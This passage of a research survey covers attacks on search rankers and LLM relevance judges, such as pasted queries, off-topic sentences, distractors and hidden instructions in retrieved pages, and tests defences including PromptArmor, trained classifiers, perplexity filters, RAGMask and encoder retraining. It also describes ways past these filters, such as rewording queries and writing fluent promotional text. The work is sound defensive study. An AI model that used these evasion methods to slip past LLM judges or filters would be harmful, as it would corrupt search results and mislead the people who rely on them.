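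The filtered results are harder to interpret because Vo and colleagues don't say which version of PromptArmor produced them. They report that the standard version removes instructions in any language but usually leaves query text in place, because a language model doesn't recognise a repeated query as an injection. They also modified the filter to look for queries, and this version removed nearly all of the direct copies. Their table of filtered results calls the filter only "PromptArmor", but its rates for query text are close to the starting rates, which fits the modified version much better than the standard one.

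Rewording the query gets some copies past even the modified filter. With filtering, reworded queries produced false-positive rates of 19% to 23% for GPT-OSS and 27% to 32% for Qwen. Vo and colleagues conclude that these rates match or exceed the starting rate. Their text and table give different starting rates, however. The conclusion holds for Qwen with either figure, but for GPT-OSS it holds only with the 19% in the text, since most of its rates are below the 22% in the table.

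The most effective text after filtering was a distractor, which is natural prose that resembles a useful passage but doesn't answer the query. It raised Qwen's rate to as much as 35%. A filter that looks for foreign text can't be expected to remove a distractor, because detecting that a passage doesn't answer the query is the judge's whole task.

Filtering can also damage passages that contain no injected text. The model sometimes deleted or changed legitimate content in them, which could lead to wrong grades.

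### Judges that reason or show their evidence

A judge that has to explain its grade would need to identify the answer, which a pasted question doesn't contain. The rationale prompt is the most direct test of this idea, and GPT-4 gave fewer high grades to nonsense stuffed with query text with it than with the basic prompt. But the rationale prompt also cut the share of ordinary passages that GPT-4 graded 2 or 3 from 53% to 31%, so some of the apparent resistance may just be stricter grading overall.

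Reasoning can instead lead newer models to give higher grades. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, had GPT-5.1 grade the TREC 2019 passages. Its average grade was 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it, while the assessors' average was 0.79. The researchers reviewed 94 passages that the reasoning model seemed to have overrated and judged the human grade to be wrong in 89 cases. In one, an assessor had given a correct legal definition of "declaratory judgment" a 0 for a query requesting that definition. Higher grades therefore don't prove that a model is easily fooled, though none of these passages contained injected text.

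Tests outside search give mixed evidence on whether reasoning protects models from misleading or irrelevant content. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models on general judging tasks that included misleading cues. Models that reason first kept to a consistent verdict about 91% of the time, compared with about 85% for other models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant passage to questions from an economics exam and tested 38 models. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but the passage reduced their accuracy as much as it did for the others. Neither study involved grading relevance, so whether reasoning helps a current judge with injected text remains an open question, which Tamber and Lin left to future work.

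If the judge quoted its evidence, a person or program could check the grade. Saha and colleagues had models highlight the parts of a relevant Wikipedia article that answered the topic. At best, human assessors had also marked about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini highlighted. The model did worse when the relevant parts were scattered through the article. Quotation is therefore an imperfect check, at least with a small model and long articles.

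A more rigid alternative is to define in advance what counts as an answer. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs for each query. Each program checks separately whether a passage is on the subject, has some answer, has the exact answer and is dedicated to the query. A fixed rule turns these results into a grade, and the final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. On the TREC collections from 2019 to 2021, the programs agreed with the assessors about as well as judges built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and grading with them costs nothing.

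The published code for one query, "when was the salvation army founded", suggests how such a judge would treat injected text. A key check looks for a sentence that mentions the founding and contains 1865 or 1878. A pasted copy of the question would fail because it contains neither year, though it would probably still count as on the subject and score 1. A passage counts as dedicated only if less than 45% of its text is unrelated. One added sentence makes up about a fifth of an average MS MARCO passage, so a passage with an exact answer and an added sentence about vodka could still score 3. These are predictions from the code, not test results. A designer could tighten the 45% limit and know exactly what had changed, which isn't possible with a language model's prompt.

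### How human assessors treat spam

All these judges are measured against human assessors, but Alaofi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that matching words influence people's relevance judgements too. Their own experiment assumes that a person would give every stuffed passage a 0. That assumption is safe for random words, but less safe for a real passage on a related subject that begins with the searcher's question.

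In TREC's web tracks of the early 2010s, assessors could grade a page −2, for junk, if it appeared useless for any reasonable purpose, while a legitimate page on the wrong subject got a 0. The passage scale that LLM judges use has no junk grade. Adding one would let a judge mark a page of random words and pasted queries as junk instead of irrelevant. It would not help with the flea passage, which is still useful despite its line about vodka.

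Crowdsourced grading tasks often include items with known answers to catch careless workers. Alaofi and colleagues recommend similar checks for LLM judges. A few nonsense passages with the query inserted would have exposed a weakness in GPT-4 that its good overall agreement with assessors concealed.

### Test collections and training labels

Researchers already rely on LLM grades. The TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, for example, used a language model to evaluate how well systems retrieved passages. But LLMs often overrate passages even without manipulation. The four small models that Yu and colleagues tested graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower.

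If a judge inflates every system's results equally, the systems still rank in the right order. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of LLM grades for the same passages and found that many of the sets gave consistent rankings of search systems, even though some were more generous than others. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison that found a similar result overall but weaker agreement on individual topics. The order is also less reliable among good systems. Saha and colleagues cite an experiment in which the rank correlation for the 20 best systems fell to about 0.51, so human and LLM grades agreed on the order of only about three in four pairs of systems.

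Injected text that fools a relevance judge does more damage than uniformly generous grading, because it favours the systems that it also fools. Suppose that one genuine passage deserves a 3 and a stuffed passage deserves a 0. System A returns only the genuine passage, while system B ranks the stuffed one first and the genuine one second. With correct grades, A has an nDCG@10 of 1 and B has 0.63. If the judge also gives the stuffed passage a 3, B's score rises to 1 and A's falls to 0.61, because A now appears to have missed a perfect result. B then leads by 0.39, when it should trail by 0.37.

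This is most likely when the ranker and the judge share a weakness. In the extreme case, they are the same model. Rahmani and colleagues describe a demonstration by Clarke and Dietz, who built a set of search results using the same approach that had produced the automatic grades for the 2024 track. The results scored consistently higher under those grades than under human ones, even though no one had altered a document.

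Alaofi and colleagues also warn that rankers trained on LLM labels could inherit the preference for query words, but they did not train a ranker to measure this. Search systems retrieve many non-relevant passages because they contain the query's words, so the risk exists even without spammers. If an LLM judge labels those passages relevant, a new ranker trained on its labels would learn to treat them as relevant too.

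GPT-4o seldom grades an irrelevant passage higher because the question has been copied into it, but it often gives the same top grade to a clean answer and to one that opens with an unrelated sentence. A ranker trained on these grades would probably not learn to rank the clean answer first.

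## Which filters and training methods help, and what do they cost?

A filter that rejects every document containing the searcher's question would also reject honest pages. Advice pages use questions as headings, and FAQ pages consist mostly of questions and answers. Some search engines also add questions to the documents they index.

Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced this technique, called doc2query, in *Document Expansion by Query Prediction*. They trained a language model on pairs of queries and relevant passages to generate queries that a given passage might answer. For a passage about the climate of Washington DC, it generated "weather in washington dc", while the real searcher had typed "what is the temperature in washington". They then added ten predicted queries to every MS MARCO passage, without marking where the original text ended, and ranked the results with BM25.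 This roughly doubled the length of an average passage, which is more than most manipulators would add.

Nogueira and colleagues found that the added queries raised MRR@10 from 0.184 to 0.215, an increase of 17%. MRR@10 scores each query as 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and averages the scores. The share of relevant passages that appeared among the first 1,000 candidates rose from 85.3% to 89.3%. About 69% of the predicted content words were already in the passage, and repeating them gave more weight to its main subject. The rest were new words, such as synonyms. Adding only the repeated words gave an MRR@10 of 0.197 and adding only the new ones gave 0.188, both lower than the 0.215 from adding both kinds.

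A later version used a stronger language model and 40 predicted queries per passage. In a comparison that also expanded the searcher's query, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* reports an MRR@10 of 0.156 without predicted queries, 0.194 with the original method and 0.214 with the later one.

A website owner who adds questions that a page answers does the same thing as doc2query. Query injection differs only in that the passage doesn't answer the question. *Doc2Query++* (2025) describes a refinement called doc2query--, which checks for this by using a relevance model to score each predicted query against the document and dropping the poor matches. A search engine could check questions in text that site owners write the same way, if it removed each question from the passage before scoring it. None of the studies here tested that.

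Predicted queries can make neural encoders perform worse, so *Doc2Query++* indexes them separately from the original text. A search engine that did this could also filter the original text without flagging the queries it had added itself.

### Rejecting documents that match the query too well

Sung and colleagues tested a rule that rejects a document if it contains too much of the query. The rule adds up the rarity weights of the query words found in the document and divides by the total for all the query words. If the result is at or above a chosen threshold, the rule drops the document and the next candidate takes its place. With a threshold of 0.95, no planted document containing the full query remained in the top ten results of their hybrid system on either SciFact or NFCorpus.

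The rule can also reject good documents. With the weights from the earlier flea example, "fleas" counts for 9.09 and "long" and "live" for 2.06 each. The motorcycle passage with the pasted question contains all three words, as does a genuine passage that begins "Fleas can live as long as a year", so both have a coverage of 1. If the manipulator leaves out "live", coverage falls to 0.84, and the threshold must be lowered to catch the passage. At 0.68, the rule rejects every passage that contains "fleas". For a one-word query, it rejects every document containing that word, whatever the threshold. Sung and colleagues therefore warn that such rules can sharply reduce the quality of results when no documents have been manipulated.

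They also tried reranking for variety, which penalizes a result for resembling those already chosen. It didn't change how often a planted document reached the top ten. The method always takes the highest-scoring candidate first, which is often a planted document.

A rule based on keyword density can also flag honest text. Thornton found that an anomaly detector flagged planted computer security posts once added keywords made up 5% or more of the text. An honest 58-word passage that mentions "fleas" three times reaches that level.

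### Filters trained on altered passages

A trained classifier can look for signs of insertion instead of counting query words. Tamber and Lin trained two such filters from ModernBERT, a small language model. The filters don't need the query, so a search engine could run them once on every passage in its collection before anyone searches.

For training, they took queries and relevant passages from MS MARCO and altered passages as in their attack experiments, randomly varying the kind, position and number of insertions. Half the training examples were altered and the rest were clean. Both filters learned from the same kinds of copied queries and keywords, but the off-topic sentences were random MS MARCO sentences for one filter and hateful ToxiGen sentences for the other.

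Each cell gives the error rate in percent for the filter trained on random sentences, then for the one trained on hateful sentences.

| Collection | Clean passages flagged | Copied queries missed | Random sentences missed | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 26.3 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| MS MARCO, 2020 queries | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 24.8 | 2.2 / 1.6 |
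| Climate-FEVER | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 10.2 | 0.7 / 18.2 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| FiQA | 3.2 / 12.6 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 0.8 / 12.9 | 0.9 / 0.4 |
| NFCorpus | 1.3 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 4.6 | 1.0 / 13.7 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| SciFact | 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 11.6 | 0.8 / 12.2 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 8.9 / 23.7 | 12.7 / 5.3 |

The filter trained on random sentences detects nearly all the altered MS MARCO passages, including those with hateful sentences, which were not in its training data. It seems to have learned to recognise sentences that don't belong. The other filter misses about a quarter of the random sentences in MS MARCO passages, probably because it relies partly on hateful language.

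That may also explain why the second filter misses more than 10% of the copied queries from Climate-FEVER and SciFact. Those queries are claims, while the copied queries used to train both filters were mainly questions. The first filter treats a claim pasted into an unrelated passage like any other sentence that doesn't belong there.

The results for copied queries probably overstate how well the filters would work on collections other than MS MARCO. Tamber and Lin pasted queries from those collections into MS MARCO passages, so only the queries differed from what the filters were trained on. For off-topic sentences, they used each collection's own passages, and the first filter's miss rate rose from 0.8% on the 2019 queries to 8.9% on TREC-COVID. The test insertions were also made the same way as the training ones. A sentence that a manipulator rewrote to fit the passage would be harder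 to detect.

### What a false alarm rate of 1.2% means

Suppose a manipulator has added off-topic sentences to 1,000 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. A filter that catches 99.2% of altered passages and wrongly flags 1.2% of clean ones would catch about 992 of the altered passages but also flag about 106,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common altered passages are. If they made up 13.8% of the collection, as spam did in Ntoulas and colleagues' web crawl, about 93% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. So a filter that is useful on the open web could be nearly useless for finding a few altered pages in a company's own documents.

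Tamber and Lin found that some false alarms were clean passages that did combine unrelated sentences, probably because a program had extracted them from web pages with complex layouts. The filter correctly detected that the text didn't fit together, but nobody had inserted it to deceive. In FiQA, informal writing and swear words seem to have confused the filter trained on hateful sentences. Its false-alarm rate of 12.6% amounts to about 7,300 of the collection's 57,638 documents.

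A search engine can limit the damage from false alarms by lowering a flagged passage's score instead of deleting it. It can also check only the candidates for each query. On MS MARCO, the first filter would wrongly flag about one in 100 candidates, and a model that needs more compute could then recheck the flagged passages.

### Larger models as filters

In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested models that need more compute on retrieved web pages. Their main filter, Kev-4B, is an open four-billion-parameter model that scores a fixed set of answers without writing text. They used it to check whether a page gives instructions to an AI system and whether the page is filler or engineered to mislead. Their main attack hides instructions in pages, but the collection also contains 1,000 pages that copy a query's wording to outrank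 the relevant page.

For queries with no hidden instructions in the collection, a filter built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 dropped 22% of the retrieved passages, and 98% of those were pages with copied wording. Kev dropped 11%, so it removed at most about half as many copied pages. Llama also rejected 18.3% of the retrieved honest pages that contained harmless instructions for human readers, while Kev rejected 2.2% (4 of 186).

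Kev took 76 milliseconds per passage and Llama about 1.15 seconds. Checking ten results one after another would take under a second with Kev and more than eleven seconds with Llama. Kev cost about $0.015 per 1,000 passages and Llama about $0.15.

A second experiment shows that a filter's position in the pipeline can matter as much as its accuracy. For each of 200 MS MARCO queries, Ghadamyari and Habibi mixed ten original passages with 20 machine-written clickbait pages. BM25 selected ten of the 30, and a language model wrote an answer from them.

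| Use of Kev | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No clickbait pages, no filter | 84% |
| Clickbait pages, no filter | 28% |
| Filter only the top ten | 23% |
| Filter all 30 before choosing ten | 83% |

Filtering only the top ten pages removed most of the clickbait, but left an average of 0.8 pages per query, usually too few to answer from. Clickbait differs from a pasted query, but filtering would also leave too few pages whenever manipulated text filled most of the top places, as the five planted copies did in earlier experiments on systems that fetched five passages.

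### Scoring a few words at a time

An advertisement makes up only part of a document, so a classifier that reads the whole document may miss it. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly therefore used a classifier that scores short, overlapping windows of text. They trained it on 15,000 passages from a study of propaganda in news articles, because propaganda and advertising use similar language. The training data included none of the advertisements the classifier had to find.

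The accuracy figures given earlier for this classifier combine missed advertisements with false alarms. When the classifier read documents in windows, it found 96% of the copied advertisements but only 49% of those written by GPT-3.5. When it read whole documents, it found 14% of the copied advertisements and 23% of GPT-3.5's.

Windows also cause more false alarms. Half the test documents were clean, so the published precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of clean documents when it read them whole and about 8% when it used windows. For copied advertisements, 92% of the flags were correct, so Parry and colleagues expect false alarms to do little harm. That share would fall to about 11% if only one document in 100 contained an advertisement, even if all the advertisements were copied.

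The classifier doesn't remove documents. Its output combines with the ranker's score as

S(q, d) = α · R(q, d) + (1 − α) · C(d)

where R is the relevance score, C is a score for how free of promotion the document is and α sets the balance between them. As printed, the paper defines C(d) as the maximum of 1 − P(s) over all windows s, where P(s) is the estimated probability that a window is promotional. This appears to be a mistake. Suppose a document has four windows, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05. The maximum of 1 − P is 0.95, exactly what the document would get without the advertisement. Taking the minimum gives 0.05 and penalizes the document as intended. The defence did push altered documents down in the experiments, so the researchers' program probably used the minimum.

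Parry and colleagues tested the effect on rankings by mixing BM25's top 100 documents for each query with an altered copy of each. When the copies had advertisements written by GPT-3.5 at the end, adding the classifier raised MonoT5's nDCG@10 from 0.506 to 0.606 and ColBERT's from 0.510 to 0.607. The first altered copy also appeared much further down the rankings.

The average reciprocal rank of the first relevant original fell slightly, from 0.815 to 0.780 for MonoT5 and from 0.837 to 0.813 for ColBERT, though neither drop was statistically significant. The researchers chose the value of α that gave the best nDCG@10, so a system that has to fix α in advance may gain less. The measure also seems to give altered copies no credit for the answers they still contain, so it may overstate how much pushing them down helps searchers.

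### Unusual text and perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it))

Random words have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can reject any text above a perplexity threshold. Such a filter works well against attacks that use a model's weights to generate nonsense, and it should also catch Tamber and Lin's scrambled passages.

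A pasted question, however, is ordinary English. If a passage has 75 tokens with an average surprise (the negative logarithm in the formula) of 3.5, its perplexity is 33. Adding an eight-token question with an average surprise of 4.5 raises the perplexity only to 36, well within the range of unaltered passages. More copies of the question might even lower it, because a language model easily predicts words that have just appeared. An off-topic sentence raises the surprise mostly where the subject changes.

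Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, tested the language model GPT-2 as a filter with four dual encoders. The filter detected optimised nonsense but couldn't distinguish passages containing copied queries from legitimate ones.

Newer attacks deliberately use fluent text. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write sentences that promote a document, and these sentences largely escaped spam filters and other detectors. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that perplexity filters and other lightweight filters were not enough on their own against its fluent attack. Combining defences in the search system with defences in the model that writes the answer gave the best protection.

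### Splitting and masking passages

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested two defences against queries copied into irrelevant documents. One of them, RAGPart, cuts each document into fragments, computes a vector for each fragment and averages different combinations of the vectors. The search then runs once for each combination, and the documents that appear most often in the results are selected. Unlike ordinary chunking, RAGPart still treats the fragments as one document.

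Averaging is meant to reduce the influence of one fragment with a pasted query. But most combinations may still include that fragment. With three fragments taken two at a time, it is in two of the three combinations. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote doesn't guarantee protection. The index also has to store a vector for each combination, which means three per document in this example and ten with five fragments taken three at a time.

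RAGMask works on the documents a search has already found. It hides a few tokens at a time and recomputes each document's similarity to the query. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes them permanently, then ranks the documents again. Hiding part of a pasted question should cause such a drop. The method adds computation to every search. With 20 candidates of 80 tokens each and five tokens hidden at a time, the encoder runs 320 extra times.

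Both defences reduced attack success on Natural Questions and FiQA, and the researchers report little loss on clean data. RAGMask's rule still has a weakness, because hiding the words that make an honest passage match the query can cause the same drop in similarity. It also can't help against off-topic text. Hiding the vodka line should raise the flea passage's similarity, so the line stays. *ProGRank*, another 2026 defence, leaves passages unaltered and adjusts only their scores, which avoids damaging honest text.

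### Retraining the encoder

Instead of adding a filter, a developer can train the ranker itself to give altered passages lower scores. The first version of Tamber and Lin's paper reports such an experiment with BGE-base. Dual encoders usually learn from batches of queries, each paired with a relevant passage. Tamber and Lin added altered passages to each batch. For query i, the quantity that training tries to make small is

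−ln( exp(qᵢ·pᵢ/τ) / (A + B + C) )

with

- A = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·pⱼ/τ)
- B = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·xⱼ/τ′)
- C = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·yⱼ/τ′)

qᵢ is the query's vector and pᵢ is its relevant passage's vector, so the numerator grows as the two become more similar. A covers the relevant passages of every query in the batch, with the other queries' passages serving as wrong answers. Ordinary training uses only A. B adds relevant passages with off-topic sentences inserted (x), and C adds random or scrambled passages with a query or its keywords pasted in (y). The loss is small when the clean relevant passage is much more similar to the query than every other passage, including its own altered copy.

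The temperatures τ and τ′ control how much differences in similarity count. Both were 0.01 in the main run. Raising τ′ to 0.011 makes training more lenient, because an altered passage then needs a similarity of 0.88 to count as much as a clean passage at 0.80.

In the table, training used random off-topic sentences and a τ′ of 0.01. The success rates are percentages averaged over all positions and numbers of insertions. "Ordinary tuning" means further training on the same data without altered passages.

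| Collection | Copied query, top-1, before → after | Off-topic sentence, top-5, before → after | nDCG@10, original | nDCG@10, ordinary tuning | nDCG@10, with altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 9.0 → 0.1 | 36.5 → 2.4 | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| MS MARCO, 2020 queries | 6.4 → 0.0 | 41.2 → 3.1 | 0.677 | 0.692 | 0.679 |
| Climate-FEVER | 62.6 → 4.6 | 79.1 → 4.1 | 0.312 | 0.236 | 0.169 |
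| FiQA | 43.4 → 0.9 | 66.7 → 3.6 | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.258 |
| NFCorpus | 30.9 → 3.9 | 86.9 → 18.3 | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.328 |
| SciFact | 62.7 → 4.7 | 94.8 → 15.1 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.638 |
| TREC-COVID | 39.2 → 0.1 | 28.1 → 3.3 | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.696 |

The protection barely reduced ranking quality on MS MARCO, which supplied the training data. It reduced it much more on other datasets, with nDCG@10 falling 14% on SciFact and 35% on FiQA compared with ordinary tuning. On Climate-FEVER, ordinary tuning caused about half the total loss, so only the rest is due to the altered passages.

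The lenient setting recovers some of the lost quality. On SciFact, it raised nDCG@10 from 0.638 to 0.691, but copied queries then reached first place 20.3% of the time instead of 4.7%. Using hateful sentences instead of random ones gave an nDCG@10 of 0.713, with copied queries reaching first place 9.1% of the time. That change affects only B, so most of the loss on SciFact seems to come from teaching the encoder to reject random off-topic sentences. On FiQA, the same change raised nDCG@10 only from 0.258 to 0.266.

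The loss may come from B treating a relevant passage with one stray sentence as a wrong answer. Many legitimate passages cover more than one subject, and an encoder trained this way may rank them lower too. Some of the passages demoted in the off-topic column may still be among the best answers, so the large drops there aren't entirely an improvement.

Tamber and Lin left this experiment out of the later version of their paper, where they say that making the rankers themselves robust is more complicated than training a separate filter. They tested only one dual encoder, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would reduce a cross-encoder's quality as much.
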